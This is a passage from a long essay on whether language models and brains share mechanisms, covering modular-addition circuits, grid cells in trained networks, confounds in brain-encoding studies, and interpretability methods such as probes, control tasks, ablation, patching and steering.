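Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. When they left only one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. This network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle but 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles. When the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention from fixed to ordinary, the networks switched rather sharply from pizza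 to clock. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly used circles.

Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of a more abstract method, much as a search algorithm remains the same algorithm whichever data structure a programmer uses to implement it. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the sets well.

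Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that the networks differ much even in detail. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to the neurons just after the attention stage. In both networks, these inputs formed the flat disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

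This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, although the two teams measured different stages of the computation. Zhong and colleagues found the clearest differences in the networks' final scores. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the shared task did lead to a shared solution, which supports Alexander's positive step. But it is hard to imagine a more favourable case, with only 3,481 possible sums and networks that had similar designs and learned by the same method. Even so, a network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) where the others formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as the same family of solutions because the disc is a flattened torus. Whether two systems "use the same algorithm" depends partly on whether one accepts that grouping.

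### Grid cells in trained networks

Alexander also mentions a torus, as an example of the brain's own strange machinery. The example comes from research on the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that contains grid cells. Unlike a place cell, a grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice. Neuroscientists think animals use grid cells for path integration, keeping track of position by adding up their own movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe good evidence for this. In one experiment, researchers removed a type of receptor in mice, which disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact. The mice became worse at path integration.

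In 2018, two teams reported similar units in artificial networks. Cueva and Wei trained networks to convert a stream of simulated movements into coordinates (*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*). Some units became grid-like, though their lattices were often square. Banino and colleagues found grid-like units in a larger system that learned to navigate (*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*). These results suggested that a network given the brain's task would find the brain's solution without further help.

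Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the type of network, the training method and the form of the output, among other things. A network passed if its position error was below 10 centimetres. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored highly enough on a measure of grid-likeness. Most networks passed, but few had even one such unit.

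Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on what they had to output. Grid cells didn't develop when the output was coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells with plain bell-shaped tuning. They appeared when each simulated place cell also had a ring of inhibition around its peak, and then only for some versions of that shape. Real place cells have no such ring. The ring favours patterns of one particular spacing, so including it partly specified a lattice before training began. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells a more realistic variety of sizes and several peaks each, the networks tracked position just as well but no longer developed grid cells.

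Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells appear when their theory predicts them and not otherwise. That theory, set out in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), attributes hexagonal grids to path integration combined with non-negative firing rates. They also report that their trained networks fit recorded neurons better than hand-designed models do. The critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, repeated in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that path integration almost never produces grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by other means. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), they concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin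 from those in trained networks.

Dorrell and Whittington think the field now largely agrees. A model's sensitivity to its parameters doesn't refute it, since the brain might use exactly those parameters, but the unrealistic place cells are a serious problem. Path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells. They emerge more reliably when a network must also encode position accurately and works under constraints like those on neurons, such as low, nonnegative firing rates. Schaeffer's group itself obtained several sets of grid cells with different spacings by adding such constraints.

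The learning rule seems to matter less than the output format. In *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024), Tang, Barron and Bogacz trained networks by predictive coding, a more brainlike rule than backpropagation, and grid cells still emerged with simulated place cells that had the inhibitory ring. A change to the output format, by contrast, removed the grid cells. An argument based on how brains and models learn may therefore rest on the wrong part of the training set-up.

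Even when grid cells appear in a network, they may not serve the function they serve in a brain. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a network with 4,096 recurrent units, some of which became grid-like. Removing the most grid-like units harmed path integration about as much as removing units at random. The network depended instead on a group of 604 units, most of which were active in stripes across the arena. Their joint activity formed a torus, and removing 200 of them disrupted the torus and left the network hardly able to track position. Only 56 of the 604 units in this group were also among the network's 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

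In the brain, the best-supported theory is that cells tuned to both place and direction of movement shift activity from one grid cell to the next, and measured connections between the cells fit this theory. The standard trained networks instead use the striped units to track movement along separate directions, then build grid cells from the result. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the two path-integration mechanisms seem fundamentally different. So although the brain and the network share a task and a striking type of cell, it would be wrong to infer the cell's function from its presence.

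### Evidence for convergence

The broadest case for convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The researchers gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as close together. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the match was still weak, reaching about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be perfect. One reason they give for convergence is that each added task rules out some of the representations a network could use.

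Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that the size of a network can inflate such scores. After they corrected for this by comparing against shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. That agreement is evidence for convergence, since nothing forced a model trained on text and a model trained on images to group things similarly. But models that represent the same items as similar could still compute differently with those representations. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms both start from numbers on a circle, so comparing neighbours at that stage couldn't distinguish them.

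A study from Brown University comes closer to showing a shared mechanism. It concerns gating, which controls what goes into working memory and what comes out. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Carney researchers show that large language model AIs can reproduce mechanisms* explains gating with a text message that asks for a dinner reservation and some groceries. Input gating stores the two requests separately, and output gating later retrieves the one needed. Many neuroscientists attribute gating to circuits linking the frontal cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

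*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) describes a small transformer trained on a task designed to study gating. The model received symbols one at a time and had to store them under separate addresses and judge whether a new symbol matched the one stored at a given address. The paper reports that the attention mechanism specialised during training in a way that mirrored input and output gating, although nobody had built gates into the network for this purpose. Ellie Pavlick, one of the researchers, points out that a transformer could have used strategies unavailable to people, such as memorising everything verbatim, and suggests that there may be something "natural" about gating as a solution.

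A result from 2006 supports that suggestion. Pavlick's collaborator Michael Frank compared a model of the brain circuits with several artificial networks on tasks of this kind. Most of the networks did much worse than the brain model. The exception was the LSTM, which also has gates. If systems without gates tend to fail at these tasks, there are probably few ways to succeed, and a transformer that succeeds is likely to have something that works as a gate.

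The gates in the transformer and the brain are alike in what they accomplish. Attention heads can select among stored representations of earlier symbols, whereas the brain circuits are thought to control which activity the frontal cortex maintains. The researchers compared the transformer with gating in earlier brain-inspired networks, so the result also depends on those networks modelling the brain correctly. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT uses something like gating when a user corrects it, but they studied a small network trained on one task.

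### When a shared goal is evidence

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one goal can have many solutions, and that a brain and a network may settle on different ones because they work under different constraints. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are $n$ possible mechanisms for a task, and that a brain arrives at mechanism $i$ with probability $p_i$ and a model with probability $q_i$. If they learn independently, the probability that they share a mechanism is

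$$P(\text{same}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,q_i.$$

If only one mechanism can do the task, the probability that both systems use the same mechanism is 1. With ten mechanisms, all equally likely for both systems, it is 0.1. If each system instead has a 0.9 probability of using the mechanism its constraints favour, and the remaining probability is spread evenly, the result is about 0.81 when the constraints favour the same mechanism and about 0.02 when they favour different ones. A shared goal is good evidence of a shared mechanism when few solutions exist or when similar constraints lead both systems to the same one. The number of mechanisms also depends on how finely one distinguishes them, as the dispute over modular addition shows.

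Nobody knows how many ways there are to predict text well, and transformers and people work under some different constraints. For example, a transformer can look up earlier tokens without loss, which a person can't do. The shared goal of prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model and a person take the same steps in understanding a sentence.

Learning by prediction is better evidence about what brains and language models represent than about how they compute. Schaeffer and colleagues note that any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will need some representation of round red objects, though they wouldn't expect its individual units to match those of a brain. Similarly, a model that predicts many different stories about tigers probably has some internal representation of the fact that tigers pounce. This part of Alexander's positive conclusion is plausible, and it could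 be true even if the model's world-model were organised quite differently from a person's. Anyone arguing for more would need to name a constraint that brains and language models share and show that networks without it find a different solution.

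## When a model's activity predicts brain recordings

Researchers can also compare a language model with a brain by giving both the same story. If the model's activations at each point in the story predict the listener's brain activity, the two systems have something in common, but it is much harder to find out what they share.

### How an encoding model works

Researchers usually build an encoding model. They record people's brain activity while those people read or hear a text. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels, magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, and electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes placed on the surface of patients' brains for medical reasons. The researchers then run the same text through a language model and save the activations from one layer, which gives a vector $x_t$ for each word or sentence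 $t$.

Next, they take part of the data and fit a regression for each voxel or electrode. The regression finds weights $w$ that bring the weighted sum $w^\top x_t$ close to the recorded response $y_t$. Because the vectors are long and the recordings are short, most researchers use ridge regression, which also penalises large weights:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \; \sum_t \left(y_t - w^\top x_t\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

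The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Finally, the researchers use these weights to predict the responses to text they held back. Some report the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, use

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_M}{\text{MSE}_I},$$

where $\text{MSE}_M$ is the mean squared error of the encoding model and $\text{MSE}_I$ is the error from always guessing the average response in the training data. Perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Brain recordings are noisy, so real scores are low. GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, scored about 0.03 on one widely used fMRI dataset. Many researchers divide by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that the noise allows. A model can therefore explain "100 per cent of the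 explainable variance" and still miss most of the recorded signal.

The score measures how well some weighted sum of the activations tracks the brain's response. It doesn't show which property of the activations is responsible. A model's vector for a word reflects the word's meaning, its place in the sentence and the text before it, and the regression uses whatever helps predict the response. The regression can also give almost no weight to most of the model's activity, so a high score doesn't show whether the rest of the model has any counterpart in the brain.

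### The results that made the comparison famous

The most cited study of this kind is by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who in 2021 tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main results. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it accounted for all the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Transformers with random, untrained parameters did surprisingly well too. Schrimpf's team concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer design may itself make computations more brainlike.

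*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) used the timing of brain activity to look for signs that listeners predict upcoming words. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded from their brains. The researchers used the vector for each word to predict brain activity before the person heard that word. Their predictions were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds in advance, and more accurate when the word was easy to guess. In a separate test, 50 people tried to guess each of the podcast's 5,113 words and were right 28 per cent of the time on average. The words that were easy for people to guess were largely the ones that were easy for GPT-2 to predict, with a correlation of 0.79.

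Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models share three computational principles: they continually predict the next word, compare the prediction with the word that arrives, and represent words in context. The researchers acknowledged that the internal mechanisms differ. Caucheteux and colleagues proposed a further parallel in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech* (2023).

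All three teams used models to learn about brains. If someone concludes that a model must understand sentences as a listener does because its activations predict the listener's brain activity, they are making the same inference in the other direction.

### The signature of prediction without any prediction

Words carry information about their neighbours. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the vector for "Holmes" can help a regression predict the brain's response to the previous word. It would then look as if the brain had anticipated "Holmes".

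A simplified case with one number per word shows how this works. Suppose that the brain responds only to the word it is hearing, and that the correlation between a word's number and the response to that word is $r$. Suppose also that the numbers for neighbouring words have a correlation of $\rho$. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between the next word's number and the current response is

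$$\text{corr}(x_0, y_{-1}) = \rho\, r.$$

With $r = 0.15$ and $\rho = 0.3$, it is 0.045. The brain has predicted nothing, but the score is above zero.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether this could account for Goldstein's findings. They first reproduced those findings with MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. A word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and the prediction was better for words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as most likely. This advantage reached 17, 25 and 46 per cent in the three listeners during parts of the period before the word. Even arbitrary vectors, which gave each word its own set of random numbers regardless of meaning, predicted brain activity before the word began.

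They then ran the same analysis on systems that cannot predict words, which they call passive control systems. In one test, they replaced the brain recordings with static word vectors. The vector for "know", for example, is the same in every sentence, so it can't contain a guess about the next word. In another test, they replaced the recordings with the sound of the speech, measured as its energy in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. Both supposed signs of prediction appeared in the static vectors and in the sound of natural speech, including when the researchers used the podcast from Goldstein's study.

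Goldstein's team had foreseen the problem and tried to correct for it. One of their checks used arbitrary vectors and left out every pair of words that occurred more than once. When Schönmann and colleagues repeated this check, the vectors still predicted the earlier sound. Goldstein's team had also removed from each vector the information it shared with the previous word. Schönmann and colleagues used a more general version of this correction. In "You know my methods", for example, they removed from the vector for "know" whatever a regression could predict from "You". Afterwards, later vectors no longer predicted earlier ones, but they still predicted the earlier sound. The corrected vector for "know" still identifies the word, so a regression can learn which sounds and brain responses usually come before it.

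A second dataset, from 27 people who heard computer-generated speech, strengthens the case. The speech was designed to reduce the effect of one word's sound on the next, and the advantage for predictable words disappeared from both the brain recordings and the sound. There was less than a tenth as much data per person, which could explain why the advantage disappeared from the brain recordings, but Schönmann and colleagues find the difference in the speech a more convincing explanation.

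Brains may still predict words, and Schönmann and colleagues point to other evidence that they do, such as people's sensitivity to small differences in how predictable a word is. They suggest using the predictability of the text itself as a benchmark, so that only a brain score above it would count as evidence of prediction. The scores from their own recordings didn't exceed it, though scores from less noisy recordings might. In *Language Models*, a commentary on the study, Antonello calls the explanation based on neighbouring words the "mirage" pathway, and warns that encoding methods can't establish causes by themselves because they are correlational.

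### Passive controls as a general test

A passive control estimates $P(A \mid \text{not } F)$, how often the evidence appears without the process. Static vectors and natural speech both produced the supposed signs of prediction, so those signs are only weak evidence that the brain is predicting.

Any claimed likeness between a brain and a model should be tested against a control that lacks the process in question, carries the same input as the system under study, and goes through the same analysis. GPT-2's own vectors would not qualify as a control here because GPT-2 predicts the next word. The same problem arises outside brain recordings when a probe can read a later word from a language model's activations. The model may have represented that word in advance, or the probe may have learned which words tend to follow the earlier ones. Training the same kind of probe on static vectors for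 the earlier words would help separate these explanations.

A negative result also needs a check, because the test may be too insensitive to detect anything. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) combined several strict tests of brain-model fit, and none of the 146 comparisons passed. To check whether the tests could detect a likeness, Jia also used one person's brain recordings to predict another's. In part of the analysis, this worked for one dataset but not for the podcast recordings. The language models' failure on the podcast recordings is therefore weak evidence against a likeness.

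### Position, word rate and shuffled data

Feghhi and colleagues, and later Hadidi and colleagues, re-examined the three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used. One problem was that Schrimpf's team had held back test sentences at random, which left other sentences from the same passage in the training data. Brain activity changes slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are similar for reasons that may have nothing to do with language.

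To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a model that contains no linguistic information. It gives similar vectors to items close together in a passage and unrelated vectors to items in different passages. With randomly chosen test items, this model did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. When the researchers held back whole passages for testing instead, its score fell to zero, as expected.

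GPT-2 XL still predicted some brain activity in the stricter test, at least in two of the datasets. The researchers then asked how much of this simpler properties could explain. If $S$ is a set of simple properties and $G$ is GPT-2 XL, the share is

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{S+G} - R^2_S}{R^2_G}.$$

For example, if the simple properties score 0.030, adding GPT-2 XL raises this to 0.035, and GPT-2 XL alone scores 0.040, the share is 87.5 per cent. Hadidi and colleagues found these shares:

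| Recordings | Simple properties | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit they explain |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, ten people reading passages | Position, word rate and static word vectors | Over 85% |
| ECoG, five people reading sentences | Position and word rate | Over 80% |
| fMRI, five people hearing stories | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

Position and word rate also explained more than 98 per cent of the fit of untrained GPT-2 XL in every dataset. Feghhi and colleagues explained why an untrained network carries this information. The network assigns a random but fixed vector to each position in the text, so sentences in the same position receive the same vectors. A simple function inside the network also gives each token's activations a slightly positive average, so their sum grows with the length of the sentence. The good scores of untrained transformers on these datasets are therefore no reason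 to think that the transformer design is especially brainlike.

With whole passages held back, the link between next-word prediction and brain score also disappeared among the 34 models that represent words in context. It appeared only when two static word-vector models, which did badly on both measures, were included.

These criticisms apply to three rather small datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one that had shuffled its data. Studies with more participants and longer stories often find that models that predict the next word better also fit brain recordings better. Position may also be a proxy for something linguistic. In the ECoG recordings, for instance, activity rises over a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning.

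A larger study still found little sign of shared computation. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Model activations predicted brain activity in all three languages. But contextual vectors didn't consistently predict it better than static ones, and the pattern across the brain hardly changed from one model layer to the next. The layers that fit best were not those a theory based on prediction would favour. Yang and colleagues think brains and models share stable information about words, which a model preserves as its layers transform the text in other ways.

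### What a good fit supports

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the argument from fit in two premises. The first is that if a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do. The second is that a particular model correlates with human data, and the conclusion is that this model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes the first premise. If researchers believed it, then whenever a model clearly failed to do what humans do, they would have to conclude that it didn't correlate with human data. Instead, when an image classifier labels a panda as a gibbon because of a change that people can't see, researchers usually try to improve the model or its training.

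The converse premise, that a model will correlate with human data if it does what humans do, is more plausible. But inferring the mechanism from the correlation is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

This is right as a point about deduction. As with reverse inference, though, the correlation can still be some evidence, and Guest and Martin themselves don't recommend deductive rules for problems of induction. But other mechanisms seem to produce the correlation too. Tosato and colleagues note that several kinds of network predict brain activity, including recurrent networks and transformers that use the words on both sides of a gap, and that researchers disagree about which kind predicts it best.

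Other researchers have defended the comparison. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations remain when the researchers shorten the models' vectors and are specific to models trained on human language. These findings make it unlikely that any sufficiently long list of numbers would fit the brain recordings equally well.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained models to predict brain activity poorly while remaining good at language modelling on the same texts. On more than 200 other tasks, these models did worse than matched models that predicted brain activity well, especially on tasks involving meaning and grammar. The researchers conclude that models need brain alignment for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that the training removed information about meaning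 and grammar needed both for the tasks and for predicting brain activity. Even so, the result is evidence that brain scores can depend on more than position and word rate.

Brain scores may also miss much of what a model learns. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and found that their fit to the brain's language areas tracked their knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning. In a shorter report on the project, AlKhamissi (2025) found that the fit was strongly related to next-word prediction only for about the first 2 billion of roughly 300 billion training tokens. A high score for the language areas is therefore poor evidence about how a model reasons.

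A good fit supports the claim that a model represents some of the same information about language as a brain does. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests that the fit may arise because training on prediction leads models to discover features that are useful for many purposes. If so, the brain could use similar features without having learned them by prediction.

### Finding units and then removing them

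Some researchers claim more specifically that particular units in a model have the same function as particular neurons or regions in a brain. Jamali, Williams and Cai reported in 2023 that some units in language models respond differently to questions about true and false beliefs, much like certain neurons in the human prefrontal cortex. But these questions also differ in wording and in the events they describe, so a difference in a unit's response doesn't show whether the model uses that unit to work out what someone believes.

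To find a person's language areas, neuroscientists use a method called a localizer, which typically compares brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues used such a contrast to find language-selective units in models and then ablated them. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), the ablations showed that the units play a causal role in language tasks, but attempts to extend the method to reasoning gave mixed results.

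A localizer finds units whose activity correlates with language, but those units might contribute nothing to the model's answers. Researchers can test this with ablation, which removes the units' contribution. If they choose the units with one set of materials and measure the damage on different tasks, the selection doesn't guarantee the result. They also need to show that other abilities remain intact, since removing some units might damage everything the model does. Static word vectors could pass the correlational part of this procedure, but they perform no task that an ablation could disrupt.

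Neuroscientists had already used the brain's organization to predict the results of such experiments. People appear to use partly separate brain networks for language and for various kinds of reasoning. On this basis, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) proposed that models would need a similar division to succeed at real-life language use, though it accepted that a system without one could in principle behave the same way. Han and colleagues later tested a more detailed version of this hypothesis.

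They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a known network in the human brain. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated the importance of each MLP neuron $i$ by attribution patching:

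$$\text{importance}_i \approx \left(a_i^{\text{alt}} - a_i^{\text{orig}}\right)\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i}.$$

Here $a_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $a_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and $D$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The derivative estimates how much a small change in the neuron would affect $D$, so the product approximates the effect of swapping one activation for the other.

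For tasks in the same domain, the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains. Arithmetic and computer code, which draw on the same network in people, also shared many neurons in the models.

Because attribution patching is an approximation, Han and colleagues also intervened directly. They replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task with those from the alternative problems, then measured how much accuracy fell on every other task.

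| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the language neurons mostly caused grammatical errors and left reasoning intact, while disrupting the physical reasoning neurons caused wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

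Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect topics rather than kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 serves as a control because it represents the meanings of words but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. It showed the division between language and everything else, but not the divisions among the three kinds of reasoning. This supports the interpretation that the neurons reflect kinds of reasoning, although GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models. Some of the neurons might instead help produce a type of answer, such as a number or an emotion word, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Tasks that require different reasoning but have the same type of answer would help test this.

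Of these results, the one for social reasoning comes closest to a claim about theory of mind, and it is the weakest. In one example, the model has to infer that someone is angry when another person takes credit for their work. The interventions show that certain neurons matter for such answers, but a model could get many of them right by associating events with emotions, without representing what anyone believes.

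Tosato and colleagues suggest that comparable effects of interventions in models and brains would indicate equivalent algorithms. *Emergent modularity in large language models* describes one attempt at such a comparison, in which researchers disrupted parts of models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. However, two systems can divide their work in the same way and do each part by different steps. Han and colleagues have good evidence that the models separate language from several kinds of reasoning, which is a similarity in organisation, but they didn't compare how a model and a person add two numbers.

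Han and colleagues also suggest that the likeness arises because both systems need to keep different computations from interfering with one another. Brains may save energy by using separate neurons for separate tasks, but that wouldn't explain the separation in language models, because nothing in their training penalises active neurons. A shared constraint like interference could make convergence likely, but to confirm the explanation researchers would have to reduce the interference in training and see whether the separation weakens.

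Methods also differ in how much separation they find. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* analyses how skills are distributed across groups of modules in language models, and finds that the models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems. It compares them most closely to the brains of birds and small mammals, whose organisation is more distributed.

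## Information that is present and information that is used

A localizer can pick out units that respond to language even if the model would answer just as well without them. Probes have the same weakness. If a probe can read a verb's tense from a model's activations, then the activations carry information about tense, but later layers may not use it.

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a pond. If someone throws block letters into the water, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. According to mainstream philosophical theories, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent it. An ordinary probe provides evidence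 only that the information is present.

Much of the information in a transformer may be there for no particular reason. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly preserves everything about its input in every layer. A powerful enough probe could therefore read any property of a text from an untrained network. Trained models can also carry information without using it. The clearest case comes from experiments on rhyme, where a probe can read the upcoming rhyme word at places that don't influence the line.

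### How much the probe does by itself

A probe can succeed by learning the task instead of reading the answer from the model. For example, a powerful classifier with enough examples can learn which words are usually nouns, and then it only needs the activations to tell it which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They took a task with 45 part-of-speech labels and made a control version by giving each word in the vocabulary a label at random. "Cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. Since the labels follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

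$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

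The three probes are equally good at naming parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at reproducing arbitrary labels. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

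The control task also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it gives a word like "love" the same label every time, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The best strategy on the control task is pure memorisation, unlike any task in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. When the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, so the score also depends on the activations. Low selectivity is still a useful warning because, as Barez and colleagues write in their survey, it leaves open whether the probe relied on spurious features.

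An untrained network can also serve as a passive control, as static word vectors did for brain recordings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe could still tell positive from negative reviews with some success. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

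These controls can show that the information was in the model and not in the probe. Researchers have to change that information to find out whether the model uses it.

### What an intervention adds

Millière and Buckner adopt the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while all other variables stay fixed. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle up won't prevent one. Similarly, an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Researchers can test this by altering that information and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

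In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver also required an effect in the other direction. Under his principle of mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism for a function if changing the part changes the function and engaging the function changes the part. Cutting the mains supply stops a computer from adding, but having the computer add doesn't change the mains voltage, so the mains supply is not part of the adding mechanism. The experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas meets this standard reasonably well, since suppressing the Texas features changed the model's answer, and a prompt about Oakland activated California features instead.

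### Ablation, patching and steering

In an ablation, the researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and lets the rest of the forward pass run. If the model then fails at a task, something in that activation helped it do the task.

A subtler version removes one kind of information and leaves the rest. Millière and Buckner describe iterative nullspace projection, in which the researcher trains a linear probe for a property such as grammatical number, then deletes the direction the probe relies on. A new probe may still detect the property in what remains, so the researcher repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Another study used the same method to flip information instead of deleting it. The researchers changed BERT's representation so that it wrongly marked a verb as inside or outside a relative clause, then checked whether the model made the agreement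 errors that linguistic theory predicts.

False positives in ablations typically come from damage that isn't specific, so researchers should also remove the same number of random units and compare the effects. False negatives typically occur because other components compensate for the one removed, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the "hydra effect". Ablating a few units can also have no effect because the information is spread across many others.

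In Millière and Buckner's example of patching, the researcher runs "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model answers "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer. Patching is more specific than ablation because the researcher predicts a particular wrong answer, which general damage is unlikely to produce. But it can only reveal variables that differ between the two prompts, so it would miss a component that represents "this is a question about capitals". Backup pathways can hide an effect in patching too.

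When steering a model, researchers often adjust the strength of the added direction until the output changes. A positive result shows that later layers respond to the direction. It is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction, since a large enough push towards "Sacramento" could produce that word even if the model normally finds capitals some other way. A negative result may only mean that the push was too weak or was applied at the wrong layer.

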